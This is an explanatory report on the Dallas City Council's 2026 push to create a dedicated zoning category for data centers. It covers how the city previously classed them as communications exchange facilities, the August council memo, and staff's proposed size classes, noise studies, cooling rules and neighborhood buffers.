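# The Dallas City Council's 2026 push for a data center land use category

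## How Dallas zoning treated data centers before August 2026

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers for storing and processing data, along with its own power and cooling equipment. The region around Dallas, Texas, has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, but in the summer of 2026 the city's zoning code had no category for them. City staff classified them under a category meant for telecommunications equipment, which let developers build them in many parts of the city without a city council vote. In August 2026, five council members asked to revisit this approach.

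### What people dispute about data centers

Data centers house servers, storage devices and networking equipment, McEachern (2026), an assistant city manager in neighboring Fort Worth, told that city's council in *Data Center Development Regulations*. Neighbors worry more about the machinery that keeps the servers running. Mesquite, a suburb on Dallas's eastern edge, wrote its own data center standards after finding that its older zoning did not address round-the-clock operation, specialized cooling, emergency generators or heavy demands on infrastructure, according to the city's *Mesquite Prepares for the Future of Digital Infrastructure*.

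Equinix, which rents out data center space, is developing an $836 million facility on Mockingbird Lane in Dallas, according to CandysDirt's *City Hall Roundup*, a column on a local real estate site. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) covers a building called DA12 at 1550 West Mockingbird, which is probably the same project or its first phase. The page lists four stories, 372,517 square feet and twenty generators, with completion due in October 2027.

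Data center noise comes mostly from cooling fans and from generators during tests and outages. There is little evidence on how much it bothers people. Residents told Fort Worth's zoning commission that they feared noise and light pollution, but the city had recorded few complaints over five years, according to FOX 4's *Fort Worth considers data center zoning rules in response to residents' concerns*. Fort Worth had only four data centers in operation, so its record is weak evidence about larger ones built closer to houses.

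The dispute over data centers near homes is partly about noise and partly about which neighborhoods are affected. Residents of Joppa, a neighborhood in southern Dallas, and of the nearby city of Red Oak fear that new rules could steer more facilities into places that already have a lot of industry, according to Focal News' *Texas Data Center Rules Could Deepen 'Sacrifice Zones' in Southern Dallas* (2026). A zoning code that keeps data centers out of office and shopping districts has to allow them somewhere else, and industrial land often has houses beside it too.

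Some data center cooling systems evaporate large volumes of water. The Houston Advanced Research Center, a nonprofit research group, estimates that existing Texas data centers use about 25 billion gallons a year and that the figure could reach 161 billion by 2030, according to Hoodline's *Dallas Data Center Boom Faces Crackdown Over Power and Water Strain* (2026). The 2030 figure is uncertain, and the state's water planning agency has been unable to forecast the industry's needs because many operators did not answer legally required surveys. Hoodline also reports that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, projects nearly 78,000 megawatts of data center demand in 2030.

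The main argument for data centers is tax revenue. Fort Worth's generated more than $83 million in property taxes over five years, FOX 4 reported. But in a survey of 31 North Texas cities and counties, summarized in the North Central Texas Council of Governments' *North Texas Data Center Growth Outpacing Local Infrastructure and Policy Readiness* (2026), 22 percent of respondents agreed that data centers bring meaningful long-term tax revenue, 22 percent disagreed, and the rest were neutral. Ninety-six percent said the water supply was under strain, and 81 percent said the electric grid was. Asked whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, 60 percent said no, 36 percent said it depends on the conditions attached, and 4 percent, which must be a single respondent, said yes.

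I would not rely heavily on those percentages. The council of governments sent the survey out through its public works, solid waste, water and sustainability groups, whose members are more likely to think about infrastructure than budgets, and it does not claim that the answers are statistically representative of the region. Still, only 16 percent of respondents said that their city or county had clear policies for judging a data center proposal, a result directly relevant to Dallas.

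### How zoning sorts buildings

A zoning code divides a city into districts and lists the land use categories permitted in each. Each category has a name, a definition and a set of conditions. City staff have to decide which category a building belongs to before anyone can tell whether it may go on a given lot and which conditions apply.

In each zoning district, the code can prohibit a use, allow it by right, or require a specific use permit (SUP). A project allowed by right needs no council vote if it meets the written rules. An SUP is the council's approval of one use on one site. The application goes through public hearings, first at the City Plan Commission, an appointed body that advises on zoning, and then at the council, which can refuse it or grant it with conditions written for that property.

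The Tamko roofing plant at 7910 South Central Expressway covers nearly 24 acres and has buildings dating back to 1946. In an April 2026 memo, city staff classed the activity there as a "potentially incompatible" industrial use, which may operate only in the Industrial Manufacturing district and only with a specific use permit (SUP) (City of Dallas, 2026). Because the property had no SUP, staff concluded that the current rules did not allow the use there, even on land zoned for industry.

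By-right approval is faster and more predictable, and applicants who follow the rules do not have to win a political vote. Dallas has been rewriting its zoning code with these advantages in mind. In a diagnostic review of the existing rules, the city lists fewer special approvals and more development by right among its goals. By-right approval works when the written rules cover the things people care about, but Dallas's rules mostly did not do this for data centers because they were written for another kind of building.

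### The communications exchange facility

Dallas classified data centers as communications exchange facilities, a use it groups with pipes, pumping stations and antennas under local utilities. The code defines such a facility as a central site for equipment that stores "voice and data transmissions" and passes them between communications companies.

That wording describes a building where telephone and internet carriers install equipment and connect their networks to each other. A modern data center partly fits this description because its servers store data and exchange it over communications lines. But the definition omits processing, which is most of what a cloud or AI facility does. The customers it describes are also communications companies, whereas a data center may serve a bank, a hospital or a single software firm.

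The neighboring categories in the code fit data centers less well. "Utility services" covers equipment run by a city, a transit authority or a licensed utility. "Telephone exchange, switching, and transmitting equipment" covers telephone service with no staff on site. The code allows it in both residential and nonresidential districts, so using it would have opened even more of the city to data centers. Even the council members who wanted the rule changed called the communications exchange facility "the closest land use" available to the planning department, in an August memo quoted by CandysDirt.

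That choice by staff determined the district list. The list under Chapter 51, the older of the city's two zoning chapters, is as follows.

| District | Communications exchange facility |
|---|---|
| Office (O-2, LO, MO, GO) | By right |
| General retail (GR) | By right |
| Light and heavy commercial (LC, HC) | By right |
| Central area (downtown) | By right |
| Industrial | By right |
| Shopping center (SC) | By right up to 50,000 square feet of floor area, otherwise prohibited |
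| Nonresidential planned development districts | Allowed where the district allows local utilities |
| Residential planned development districts | Prohibited unless the district specifically lists the use |
| Other residential districts, and the O-1, NO and NS districts | Not on the list of permitted districts |

The newer chapter uses different district names but follows a similar pattern. Focal News' *Dallas Weighs First-Ever Data Center Zoning Rules as Industry Booms* (2026) describes data centers as permitted by right in several industrial, commercial, mixed-use, office and central-area districts.

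No row in the table calls for an SUP. Chapter 51 either allows a communications exchange facility outright or prohibits it, so the council had no routine way to consider individual projects on their merits. Planned development districts are areas with their own custom ordinances, and a nonresidential one could allow data centers without mentioning them. If its ordinance allowed local utilities, perhaps to make room for a switching station years earlier, a server building could be allowed under the same wording.

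The category does carry some conditions. Chapter 51 requires one parking space for every 5,000 square feet, with more for any offices, which for a building of DA12's size comes to about 75 spaces. It doesn't give these buildings a height exemption that other utility structures get. It bans aboveground storage tanks except those that feed emergency generators, and caps those at 11,000 gallons in nonresidential districts unless the owner encloses them or screens them fully from view. The drafters evidently expected these buildings to have backup power, but only on a modest scale.

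The conditions did not limit water use or electrical load, set a standard for cooling equipment, or require a noise study or a special distance from homes. General city rules still applied, including the noise regulations that bind every property owner, but a developer did not have to show in advance that a data center would meet them.

Some smaller equipment faces stricter rules under the same chapter. Most above-ground utility equipment needs a residential adjacency review, a check on how a project affects nearby homes, once it exceeds 150 square feet of floor area or ten feet in height. A communications exchange facility does not need this review. In a general retail district, a single-pole cell tower taller than 65 feet needs an SUP, and the city must mail notice of the hearing to every property owner within 500 feet. A data center in that district requires neither the permit nor the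 notice. An electrical substation, which a large data center may require, is also allowed by right in most nonresidential districts.

### Why there are two chapters

The Dallas Development Code has two versions of its zoning rules, Chapters 51 and 51A, because the city adopted a new code in the 1980s without repealing the old one. Chapter 51A automatically governs land that the city annexed or rezoned on or after March 1, 1987, according to Zoneomics' *Dallas City Zoning Code*, an online copy of the ordinances. Before that date, an applicant for a zoning change could choose to proceed under either chapter.

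Chapter 51 still governs property that depends on it, so two lots in Dallas can be subject to different lists of districts and uses. A new data center definition in Chapter 51A alone would leave the old communications exchange rule in force on Chapter 51 land. The August request therefore named both chapters, as KERA News' *Dallas could be next Texas city to regulate data center land use* reported.

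### From application to permit

Suppose a developer wants to build a four-story data center on a vacant lot it owns in an industrial district. City staff treat the building as a communications exchange facility, which the district allows by right, so the developer doesn't need a zoning change. This removes most of the public's part in the process, because the City Plan Commission holds no zoning hearing, the council takes no vote, and the city sends neighbors no hearing notice.

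The planning and development department then reviews the building plans and inspects construction under Chapters 51, 51A and 52, according to the City of Dallas' *2025-2026 Dallas Development Guide*. Reviewers check whether the design meets the rules on matters such as height, parking and safe construction. They do not consider whether the city needs another data center or whether the block is a sensible place for one. Neighbors may object to the department or a council member, but staff cannot refuse the permit on that basis if the plans comply. After the inspections, the city clears the finished building for use.

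State checks do not necessarily fill the gap. Backup generators emit pollutants, so a data center may need an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that favors stricter rules for the industry, told a state House committee in August that a "minor source" permit, the kind for lower emissions, allows construction with no public notice. Under that rule, residents could miss a project at the state level as well as at City Hall. The group also argued that some developers seek permits for a large project in phases so that each part stays under the minor-source threshold, but this is an opponent's interpretation of their conduct.

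The council still had influence over some projects. A developer whose land lay in the wrong district had to request rezoning, which requires hearings and a vote, and one who wanted a local tax break had to ask the council for that too. A company with suitably zoned land and enough money of its own needed neither. Chad West, the council member who led the August request, wrote in a social media post quoted by KERA News that data centers were allowed by right in many nonresidential areas "with little oversight."

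### The industry's scale and the February 2026 review

The Dallas–Fort Worth area has roughly 243 data centers, according to the newest regional count, which Hoodline reported in February 2026 and credited to the City of Dallas. Dallas zoning applies only to those inside the city limits.

Counts of data centers in Texas vary widely. KERA News, citing The Texas Tribune, gives a range of roughly 300 to 537, plus at least 248 planned. Ning Lin, a University of Texas economist, put the number above 400, most of them around the Interstate 35 corridor that runs south from Dallas, according to Industry Insider. Public Citizen's *Texas Data Center Policy Guide* (2026) counts 605 as of March 2026. The compilers probably disagree about what qualifies, since a server room in an office block and a campus of several buildings can each count as one.

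Electrical capacity is a better measure of size. Texas had 26 gigawatts of data center capacity existing or under construction in August 2026, twice Virginia's 13, according to figures from the real estate firm JLL cited by the North Central Texas Council of Governments. Another firm, Cushman & Wakefield, ranked Dallas first among the world's primary data center markets that year, although Northern Virginia still had the most installed capacity. Inside the city, the developer Crow Holdings was planning a 245-megawatt campus that could include Dallas Market Hall.

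CandysDirt reported that Dallas had seen less public conflict over data centers than several of its neighbors. The Environmental Commission, an advisory body, made the first move at City Hall in February 2026, when it voted to begin a formal review of the industry. Hoodline reported the vote in an article that it labels AI-assisted and that draws on a city presentation. Commissioners asked staff to work with Dallas Water Utilities on measuring how much water data centers already used, to include data centers in the wider zoning rewrite, and to bring draft code language to a special planning session.

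Besides water and power, commissioners cited the state environmental agency's backlog of about 1,400 enforcement cases as a reason for Dallas to write its own rules instead of relying on state permits. The presentation also warned against one-off deals that would commit city resources for years without consistent standards.

The commission could ask for new code language, but only the council can amend the development code, according to the City of Dallas' *Code Amendments* page. None of the amendments in process on that page concerned data centers. They dealt with subjects such as trucking, private game clubs and habitat gardens. The page also carries the agenda for an advisory committee's meeting on February 3, 2026.

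## The five members' request and what the council decided

On August 11, 2026, five of the Dallas City Council's fifteen members asked their colleagues to consider new zoning rules for data centers. Chad West of District 1 filed the request. According to CandysDirt, the other signers were Paul Ridley (District 14), Gay Donnell Willis (13), Laura Cadena (6) and Zarin Gracey (3). By early December city staff had preliminary recommendations, but it is unclear whether the council held the vote the five members wanted.

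### The memo of August 11

The members used a five-signature memo, which puts an item on the council's agenda. Such requests are fairly routine in Dallas. The City Secretary's log for 2025, City of Dallas' *City Council Memos*, lists six between January and mid-June, including requests for briefings. Passing an item takes eight votes when all members are present, so the five signers needed at least three more votes.

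West, Gracey and Cadena had signed a similar memo in November 2025, along with Adam Bazaldua and Paula Blackmon. It concerned two industrial sites, one of them the Tamko roofing plant. The signers directed the city manager to hire a consultant to calculate a sum under the code's rules on nonconforming uses, meaning uses that were lawful when they began but that later zoning no longer allows. The manager was to brief a council committee and schedule a vote within 30 days of the consultant's answer, according to the City of Dallas. In April 2026, staff were still supplying background on the two sites. A memo of this kind can therefore lead to months of staff work before a vote, though staff had not necessarily missed a deadline, since the 30 days ran from the consultant's answer.

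In the data center memo, the members proposed a hearing to amend both zoning chapters, 51 and 51A. KERA News quoted the two options they wanted considered: "amending provisions relating to communications exchange facilities" or "creating a new 'data center' land use with appropriate regulations."

Under the first option, data centers would stay in the same category as the buildings where telephone and internet carriers connect their networks. The council could add conditions to that category or allow it in fewer districts. This would probably be simpler, but the carriers' buildings would also have to meet the new conditions unless the drafters exempted them.

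A separate data center category would avoid that problem, but the drafters would need to draw a clear boundary between the two uses. Otherwise, a developer who preferred the older, looser rules could argue that a server building was still a communications exchange facility. The members did not choose between the options. In December staff proposed a use called a "Data and Communications Exchange Facility," a name that seems to combine the two.

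The members also left the details to staff, whom they asked to find out which planning practices work best for this kind of growth and to suggest code changes that would match them.

### The arguments for and against

The five members complained mainly that data centers were spreading through Dallas "with very little tailored oversight." They wrote that the rules for communications exchange facilities "fall short of a more modern local regulatory landscape." West told CandysDirt that many residents worried about energy use, water use and whether data centers fit in an urban setting. He said the city should make sure the centers were "zoned and regulated appropriately rather than allowed by right."

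West went further than the memo, which asked for "appropriate regulations." A new land use category can meet that request while still allowing data centers by right, with better conditions attached. But West also wrote on social media about giving residents and the council more say on "if and how" data centers are built. Written standards mostly govern how a developer builds. To decide whether a particular data center can be built on suitably zoned land, the council would need something like a specific use permit (SUP).

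The request came as the local data center market was growing quickly, and no single local fight prompted it. The real estate firm CBRE had projected that the Dallas–Fort Worth data center market could double in size by the end of 2026. In 2025 the developer Ray Washburne, frustrated with the city over its convention center plans, threatened to sell the former Dallas Morning News headquarters downtown to a data center company. Zoning may not have been much of an obstacle to such a sale, because the old code allowed communications exchange facilities by right in downtown's central area districts. The city later bought much of the property for $51 million. CandysDirt mentioned the episode as background and did not report that it prompted the memo.

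Neither KERA News nor CandysDirt quoted a council member who opposed the request. A member could have argued that data centers bring investment and property tax revenue, as their supporters elsewhere in Texas do. That argument might have carried some weight in Dallas, which had a budget shortfall of roughly $30 million and had put many city employees on mandatory furlough that summer. A member could also have objected that requiring more council approvals would conflict with the city's zoning rewrite, which aims for fewer of them. There is no evidence that any member made either argument.

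### A vote to authorize a hearing

The members asked for two separate decisions. According to KERA News, they wanted a public hearing on a council agenda within 30 calendar days, or by September 10, at which the council would decide only whether to authorize a later hearing on the code itself. CandysDirt reported instead that a hearing on updating the code would take place within 30 days. KERA's account is more reliable here because it follows the memo's wording closely.

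The memo therefore set no deadline for new rules. A yes vote in early September would have started work on an amendment without immediately changing where data centers were allowed by right. The extra vote lets a council majority decide whether a subject deserves a code amendment before the city spends months on one.

The members did not ask for a ban or a moratorium, which is a temporary stop on accepting or approving development applications. They also did not ask staff to withhold permits while the council considered the request. A developer with land in an eligible district could keep applying under the old category.

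Some coverage blurred the difference between this request and a moratorium. The Dallas Observer article *Data center bans have been challenged, but Dallas wants more control* (Ruby, 2026) accurately described the request as one for a vote on a land use specific to data centers. But the newspaper titled the web page "Dallas joins Fort Worth, Austin in pursuing data center stop" for browsers and search engines. The confusion is understandable, since Fort Worth's council had taken its first vote toward a 90-day moratorium on the day of the Dallas memo.

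Also that August, Governor Greg Abbott announced a statewide moratorium. It required audits by the Public Utility Commission of Texas and ERCOT, the grid operator, before any data center project could move forward. Projects that did not meet the two bodies' requirements would be refused a grid connection. The moratorium regulated grid access rather than land use, so a Dallas project could comply with the zoning code and still have to wait for the state.

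### How Dallas amends its development code

The council, the City Plan Commission, city staff or a member of the public can request an amendment to the Dallas Development Code. The planning and development department drafts the text and takes it to the Zoning Ordinance Advisory Committee (ZOAC), whose members the City Plan Commission appoints.

ZOAC works through the draft with staff in open meetings, and the chair generally invites public comment at the end of the discussion. The committee makes a recommendation to the commission, which holds a public hearing. If the commission approves the amendment, the council holds its own hearing and makes the final decision.

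This route does not appear to have changed since 2025. The City of Dallas' *Code amendments (ZOAC)* page describes it in the same terms in the version covering the committee's 2025 meetings and in the 2026 version. The city's *Zoning Ordinance Advisory Committee (ZOAC) Meeting* (2026), a packet for the April 7 session, shows that ZOAC was still reviewing amendments that spring. The rules on public notice may have changed, though, because one item in the packet would bring the city's notification requirements into line with House Bill 24, a state law.

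Another item in the packet is an example of the committee's work. Texas had passed a law protecting home businesses that have little effect on their neighbors, and on February 9 staff opened an amendment to make the Dallas code comply. Their first proposal only deleted a ban on selling products at the home. On March 3, ZOAC members asked about occupancy limits, pool rentals, vehicle repair and enforcement, then voted unanimously to hold the item until April. Staff came back with a much broader rewrite that also removed a floor area limit and added a neighborhood compatibility test. They prepared parallel changes to Chapters 51 and 51A, which a data center amendment would also require.

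A narrow amendment that state law required had spent two months in the process without reaching the commission. Data center rules involve more choices and more money, so I expect them to take longer.

Larger amendments can take years. ZOAC discussed changes to the city's off-street parking rules in January 2024, but the commission did not vote on them until March 20, 2025. The commission changed several of ZOAC's recommendations. The council's Economic Development Committee was then briefed on April 7 and made its own recommendations on May 5, and the city scheduled the council's hearing and vote for May 14, about eight weeks after the commission's vote, according to the City of Dallas's *Parking Code Amendment*.

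Parking rules affect nearly every kind of building, so changing them probably took longer than a typical code change would. Still, three bodies had a chance to revise the parking proposal before it reached the full council, and the same could happen to whatever staff recommend for data centers.

### The record from February to December 2026

| Date in 2026 | Body | Action on data centers | Vote |
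|---|---|---|---|
| February | Environmental Commission | Began a formal review and asked staff for policy options | Passed, with no count reported |
| August 11 | Five council members | Asked for a vote to authorize a hearing on the code | None needed |
| By September 10 | City Council | Deadline the members set for the authorizing item | Unconfirmed |
| September to November | ZOAC and City Plan Commission | None reported | None reported |
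| December 7 | Economic Development Committee | Briefing on staff's preliminary recommendations | No final vote scheduled |

No date, vote count or account of a debate has been found for the authorizing vote, which is the most important gap. Focal News's December report on the staff recommendations covers the August memo and the committee briefing but mentions no council vote between them.

The council may have approved the request, but the recommendations staff had produced by December are weak evidence that it did. City staff can start a code amendment themselves, and the five members had asked them directly for research and advice, so staff could have done all of this work without an authorizing vote.

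The council could also have sent the request to a committee. The City Secretary's log has a June 2025 entry titled "Five-Signature Memorandum Referral," which suggests Dallas sometimes handles these memos that way. The title doesn't show who referred that memo or where it went, and nothing ties the practice to the data center request. The result of the members' request remains unknown.

The early 2026 version of the City of Dallas's public list of code amendments in process had no data center item. But it also left out the home business and notification amendments that ZOAC was considering that spring. The list evidently omits some amendments that are under way, so it doesn't show whether ZOAC or the commission took up data centers in the fall.

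Other cities were moving faster than Dallas. On October 29, San Antonio's council voted to require council approval for every new data center (Sundeen, 2026, *San Antonio leaders will now have to OK every new data center*).

### Was the December briefing the first formal step?

Staff were to brief the Economic Development Committee at 3 p.m. on Monday, December 7, on preliminary recommendations for a dedicated land use category, along with standards for noise, water use and distance from neighborhoods. The recommendations would still allow some facilities to be built by right, which is less restrictive than what West had called for in August.

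Focal News called the briefing the city's "first formal step" toward regulating the industry. The outlet seems to have written at least part of its report before the meeting, since the summary says the committee "gets a briefing Monday" while the opening paragraph describes the briefing as having happened. The report is useful for learning what staff planned to present but is poor evidence of how committee members responded.

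The "first formal step" description is hard to defend. Hoodline reported that the Environmental Commission had already voted for its own formal review in February. The August memo, a signed, official request for council action, also came four months before the briefing, and Focal News described the memo in the same report.

A stricter standard for what counts as a formal step would not justify the phrase. It might exclude actions by the Environmental Commission, which is advisory, and by five council members, who are not a majority, but it would also exclude a committee briefing with no final vote scheduled. The city describes the formal stages of an amendment as ZOAC's recommendation, the City Plan Commission's hearing and the council's hearing. There is no confirmed record of any of these for data centers.

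The briefing may have been the first time that a council committee saw specific recommendations for data center rules, which would be a milestone, though a smaller one. Unlike the parking briefings, it came before the commission voted. If the data center proposal had not yet gone to ZOAC, as the word "preliminary" suggests, most of the usual process was still ahead. If the commission moved quickly and approved a draft in late January 2027, the council would vote on it in late March at the pace of the parking amendment.

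## What the proposed category would require

Dallas city staff want to create a land use category for data centers and apply noise and cooling standards to at least some of them. The fullest account of their recommendations is *Dallas Weighs First-Ever Data Center Zoning Rules* (The Dallas Focal, 2026), which covers the presentation staff prepared for the December committee briefing. The recommendations are an outline and have not yet been written as ordinance language, and it is still unclear which projects would be exempt from the new standards.

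### The definition

Staff call the proposed use a "Data and Communications Exchange Facility." According to The Dallas Focal, it would cover a facility whose specialized computers primarily store, process and distribute large amounts of data for businesses, governments or cloud companies.

The word "process" fills the largest gap in the old definition, and the customers no longer have to be communications companies.

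The terms "primarily" and "large amounts" would exclude ordinary server rooms, so a hospital with servers in its basement would still be classified as a hospital. Neither term has a numerical threshold, so staff would have to judge harder cases, such as an old office building with servers on half its floors.

The definition leaves some doubt about whether the new category covers the carriers' buildings that the old one was written for, though the new category's name suggests it does. If staff keep those buildings in the category, lighter rules for small facilities would exempt many of them from standards meant for much larger buildings, since a carrier's switching site may need little floor space.

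The proposed definition would not permit cryptocurrency mining, in which operators run computers around the clock to earn digital coins. A mine affects its neighbors much as a data center does, with high electricity use and rows of cooling fans, so a miner could fairly complain of unequal treatment. One reply is that mines often use cheaper, more open structures, which can make them louder.

Excluding cryptocurrency mining from the data center category would not necessarily ban it from Dallas. A miner could ask staff to classify the operation under another use, much as staff once put data centers in a telecommunications category. If the city wants a ban, the drafters should write one explicitly. They would also need a way to deal with a tenant who mines in a few rented racks of an ordinary data center.

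### Size classes and development types

Staff sorted data centers into four classes by floor area. The last column below, added for this report to give a sense of scale, shows the electrical load of each class at an assumed 100 watts per square foot.

| Floor area (square feet) | Typical facility, according to staff | Load at 100 watts per square foot |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 or less | One organization's own computing | Up to 5 MW |
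| 50,000 to 500,000 | Most colocation and enterprise data centers | 5 to 50 MW |
| 500,000 to 1 million | Very large colocation and enterprise data centers | 50 to 100 MW |
| 1 million or more | Almost exclusively hyperscale, often several buildings running AI workloads | 100 MW or more |

An enterprise data center serves the organization that owns it, while the operator of a colocation center rents space to many customers. Equinix's DA12, at 372,517 square feet, would count as a colocation center.

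Floor area is an imperfect guide to how a data center affects its surroundings, because some operators fit far more computing into the same space than others. The Greater Edwards Aquifer Alliance (GEAA), a water protection group, and Public Citizen raised this issue in comments on San Antonio's draft rules and suggested defining a large data center as one that needs more than 25 megawatts (GEAA and Public Citizen, 2026). A building that uses 100 watts per square foot reaches that level at 250,000 square feet, while one that uses 500 watts reaches it at 50,000. Dallas would put the 50,000-square-foot building in its smallest class.

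Floor area has the advantage that a plan reviewer can measure it before construction and it rarely changes afterward, whereas an operator can raise a building's electrical load by replacing the servers. Dallas could use both measures and apply the stricter result. GEAA and Public Citizen cite DeKalb County, Georgia, and Nashville, Tennessee, for having several definitions that reflect size and intensity.

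The drafters also have to decide whether to count floor area by building or by site. Four buildings of 240,000 square feet each would fall in the second class if counted separately and the third if counted together. Staff's description of the largest class mentions multiple buildings, so they may intend to count the whole site, but a developer would want that in writing. Neighbors would too, because counting by building would give developers a reason to split a campus into smaller buildings.

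Staff are also considering four types of development:

- Adaptive reuse converts an existing building, such as an old office block or warehouse.
- Infill puts a new building on an empty or underused lot in a built-up area.
- Brownfield redevelopment reuses land that earlier industry may have contaminated.
- Greenfield construction takes place on land that nobody has built on before.

A building converted into a data center may already have power and water lines, but its walls and roof may not suit heavy cooling equipment, and houses already stand nearby. A greenfield site offers more room for buffers, but the city may have to extend its pipes.

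Under the recommendations, some combinations of data center size and type could still be allowed by right, while others would have to meet additional standards. It is unclear which combinations would fall into each group, or whether any would need a specific use permit (SUP). The two groups may also differ less than they seem to, since additional written standards don't by themselves require a council vote.

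GEAA and Public Citizen argued in San Antonio that no data center should be allowed by right, and noted that model ordinances and other cities often call for a special or conditional permit. A permit hearing lets a council consider the effects on a particular street or school, but it doesn't guarantee a quieter building. If Dallas writes good standards, the case for a permit is strongest for the largest campuses, where one decision affects many people and designs vary most.

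Easier terms for brownfield projects could add to fears in Joppa and Red Oak that new rules will steer data centers toward industrial areas. Abre' Conner, who tracks data centers for the NAACP, described that outcome in Focal News as "deepening those sacrifice zones." The usual defense, that reusing damaged land spares open land and may pay for a cleanup, is a reason to redevelop the land but not to relax the noise standard for the people next to it.

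### Noise studies

Projects subject to the additional standards would need a 72-hour noise study before development. After development, they would need a second study showing that they comply with the city's noise regulations. Those regulations already apply to every property, so the draft would not by itself tighten the noise limit for any data center. The main change is that the developer would have to produce evidence, whereas today a neighbor usually has to complain first.

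The existing noise limits apply at the lot line and use A-weighted decibels (dBA), a scale that adjusts sound levels for human hearing. At the edge of a residential district, the limit is 56 dBA by day and 49 dBA between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Industrial districts have higher limits, up to 70 dBA by day in the heaviest one, but the residential limit applies where an industrial lot meets a residential district. Each reading is an average over eight minutes.

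A property may exceed the usual limit where background noise is already high, but by no more than five decibels above that background. A short reading beside a busy road at rush hour could therefore produce a generous allowance. A 72-hour study covers 540 eight-minute periods and three full nights, so it measures much better how quiet a street gets when people are trying to sleep.

The first study would take place before the data center exists, so it could record only background noise. To predict compliance, an acoustic engineer would have to combine those readings with manufacturers' noise figures for the fans, chillers and generators, and then model how the sound travels. It is unclear whether Dallas would require that model. Without it, the first study would provide a baseline but little warning that the data center might not comply.

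The timing of the second study matters just as much, because operators often fill a data center over several years and cooling fans work hardest in hot weather. A building could pass a test in its first January, with half the racks empty, and then exceed the limit in its third August. The ordinance could fix this by requiring a test near full load, or a repeat test once the building is full.

Three days of measurement is a small expense for a project like Equinix's $836 million facility, and moving a row of fans costs less during design than after installation. Developers could still object that two studies add cost and delay to enforce a limit they already have to meet. A better objection is that a developer could follow the approved design, spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then fail the second study. The ordinance should say what happens in that case. Sound walls and quieter fans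 can fix many failures, so a fixed period for repairs would be more useful than an immediate threat to close the building.

The limits may miss part of the problem. In Joppa, the southern Dallas neighborhood founded by formerly enslaved people, a small data center operates about a quarter-mile from homes. Miriam Matthews, who lives there, told Focal News that its hum is continuous and carries at night. A-weighting lowers the reading for low-pitched sound, by about 19 decibels at 100 hertz, so a deep hum can stay under the limit and still bother people indoors. There is no published measurement of the Joppa site, so it is unclear whether it complies.

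The background exception could also let noise build up. The city defines background noise as sound from every source except the one under review, so one data center's hum counts as background when staff consider the next. On a street with a nighttime background of 48 dBA, the first data center could produce 53 dBA, bringing the total to about 54, and the allowance for the second could then rise to about 59. The council could prevent this by judging later projects against the first project's original 72-hour study. The regulations treat all the equipment on one property as a single source, so a developer can't raise the allowance by adding buildings to one campus.

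The current rules appear to allow ten extra decibels when a noise lasts up to twenty minutes and stays off for at least four hours, which could cover a routine test of a backup generator but not its use in a long outage. City of Mesquite's *Ordinance No. 5259* (2026) covers data centers, backup generators and the city's noise offenses together. Dallas staff propose relying on existing limits, which makes the amendment simpler but leaves the weaknesses of those limits in place.

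### Closed-loop and water-free cooling

The same projects would have to use a closed-loop cooling system or an alternative that needs no water. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, and the cooling system has to move that heat outdoors. In a common design, water carries the heat to a cooling tower, where fans blow air through the falling water and some of it evaporates. Each gallon that evaporates removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing one megawatt-hour this way evaporates about 400 gallons. The operator has to replace that water and also drain some of the remaining water, because minerals build up in it.

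A closed-loop system circulates fluid through sealed pipes. The fluid picks up heat indoors, releases it through fan-cooled outdoor coils, and returns to the building. The operator fills the loop once, then occasionally tops it up or changes the fluid. If air alone cools the coils, the system uses very little water from day to day.

The drawback of dry cooling is that it uses more electricity. Air can't cool the fluid below the outdoor temperature, which is often close to 100 degrees Fahrenheit on a Dallas summer afternoon. Evaporation can cool it well below that unless the air is very humid. A dry system therefore has to run its fans harder in hot weather and often needs compressors, like those in a home air conditioner. This extra demand peaks on the same afternoons as other customers' demand. Some newer servers accept warmer cooling fluid, which reduces the extra electricity use.

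"Closed-loop" can also mislead. A designer can accurately describe the loop inside a building as sealed, even if it connects to an evaporative tower outside that uses plenty of water. In Fort Worth, McEachern told zoning commissioners that closed-loop systems would recycle water and reduce evaporation, according to KERA News' *Zoning commissioners deny data center rules* (2026). Reducing evaporation is a weaker goal than ending it. Dallas staff list "water-free" cooling as the alternative, which suggests that they want to save most of the water, but the ordinance would need to regulate the outdoor equipment to ensure that.

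Plan reviewers could check the type of cooling equipment before issuing a permit, but measuring the building's actual water use would require a meter. The City of Fort Worth's *Data Centers* page lists recommendations that include submeters, reports from each facility and public release of combined figures where the law permits. A similar rule in Dallas would help with a problem the Environmental Commission identified in February, when it asked staff to measure how much water data centers were already using.

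An operator could reasonably argue that the city should limit water use and leave the choice of equipment to engineers. The draft could, for instance, rule out an evaporative system that runs on treated wastewater, even though it would take little from the drinking supply. Fort Worth's recommendations call for judging reclaimed water case by case. Denton, north of Dallas, has considered amendments that would require both water and wastewater studies and closed-loop or free-air cooling, which uses outside air directly, according to KERA News' *Denton moves toward data center moratorium; City Council weighs stricter development rules* (2026). A rule about equipment is easier to enforce, though, and doesn't depend on an operator's forecast of its own water use.

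The cooling rule may make the noise rule harder to meet. Dry cooling systems move a lot of air, which usually requires more fans or faster ones. A developer can reduce the noise with larger, slower fans and sound walls, but those take space and money. Staff should therefore review the cooling design and the noise model together.

### Sites that border homes

Staff also recommended a rule for property that abuts a residential zoning district. The Dallas Focal mentions "neighborhood buffers" in its summary but gives no distance, so the rule may involve a setback, a landscaped strip or both.

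Fort Worth's proposals illustrate the range of possible requirements. Staff there proposed a 50-foot landscape buffer along neighboring homes, with evergreen trees and fencing, KERA News reported. The city also lists a recommended 350-foot "Neighbor Protection Distance" between data centers and sensitive receptors, a term that usually covers places such as homes and schools. The distance would increase for taller buildings. Fort Worth's existing rules treat data centers like other industrial buildings, with a front setback of up to 20 feet where they face homes, according to the city.

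Trees partly screen a building from view but block little sound. Distance reduces noise and makes a large wall less imposing from a neighboring yard, but it uses land. Along a 600-foot property line, a 50-foot strip takes up about 0.7 acres and a 350-foot strip about 4.8. On a small infill lot, requiring a 350-foot strip would effectively ban data centers.

Developers would probably prefer a noise limit to a fixed setback because they could meet it with better equipment. *Fort Worth's Data Center Test* (Chernicoff, 2026), a trade press article, suggests that Fort Worth's framework could make community compatibility measurable. Residents can answer that a setback still works when equipment wears out, and that anyone can check it with a tape measure. It would be sensible to use both, with a modest minimum setback and a noise limit as the main protection.

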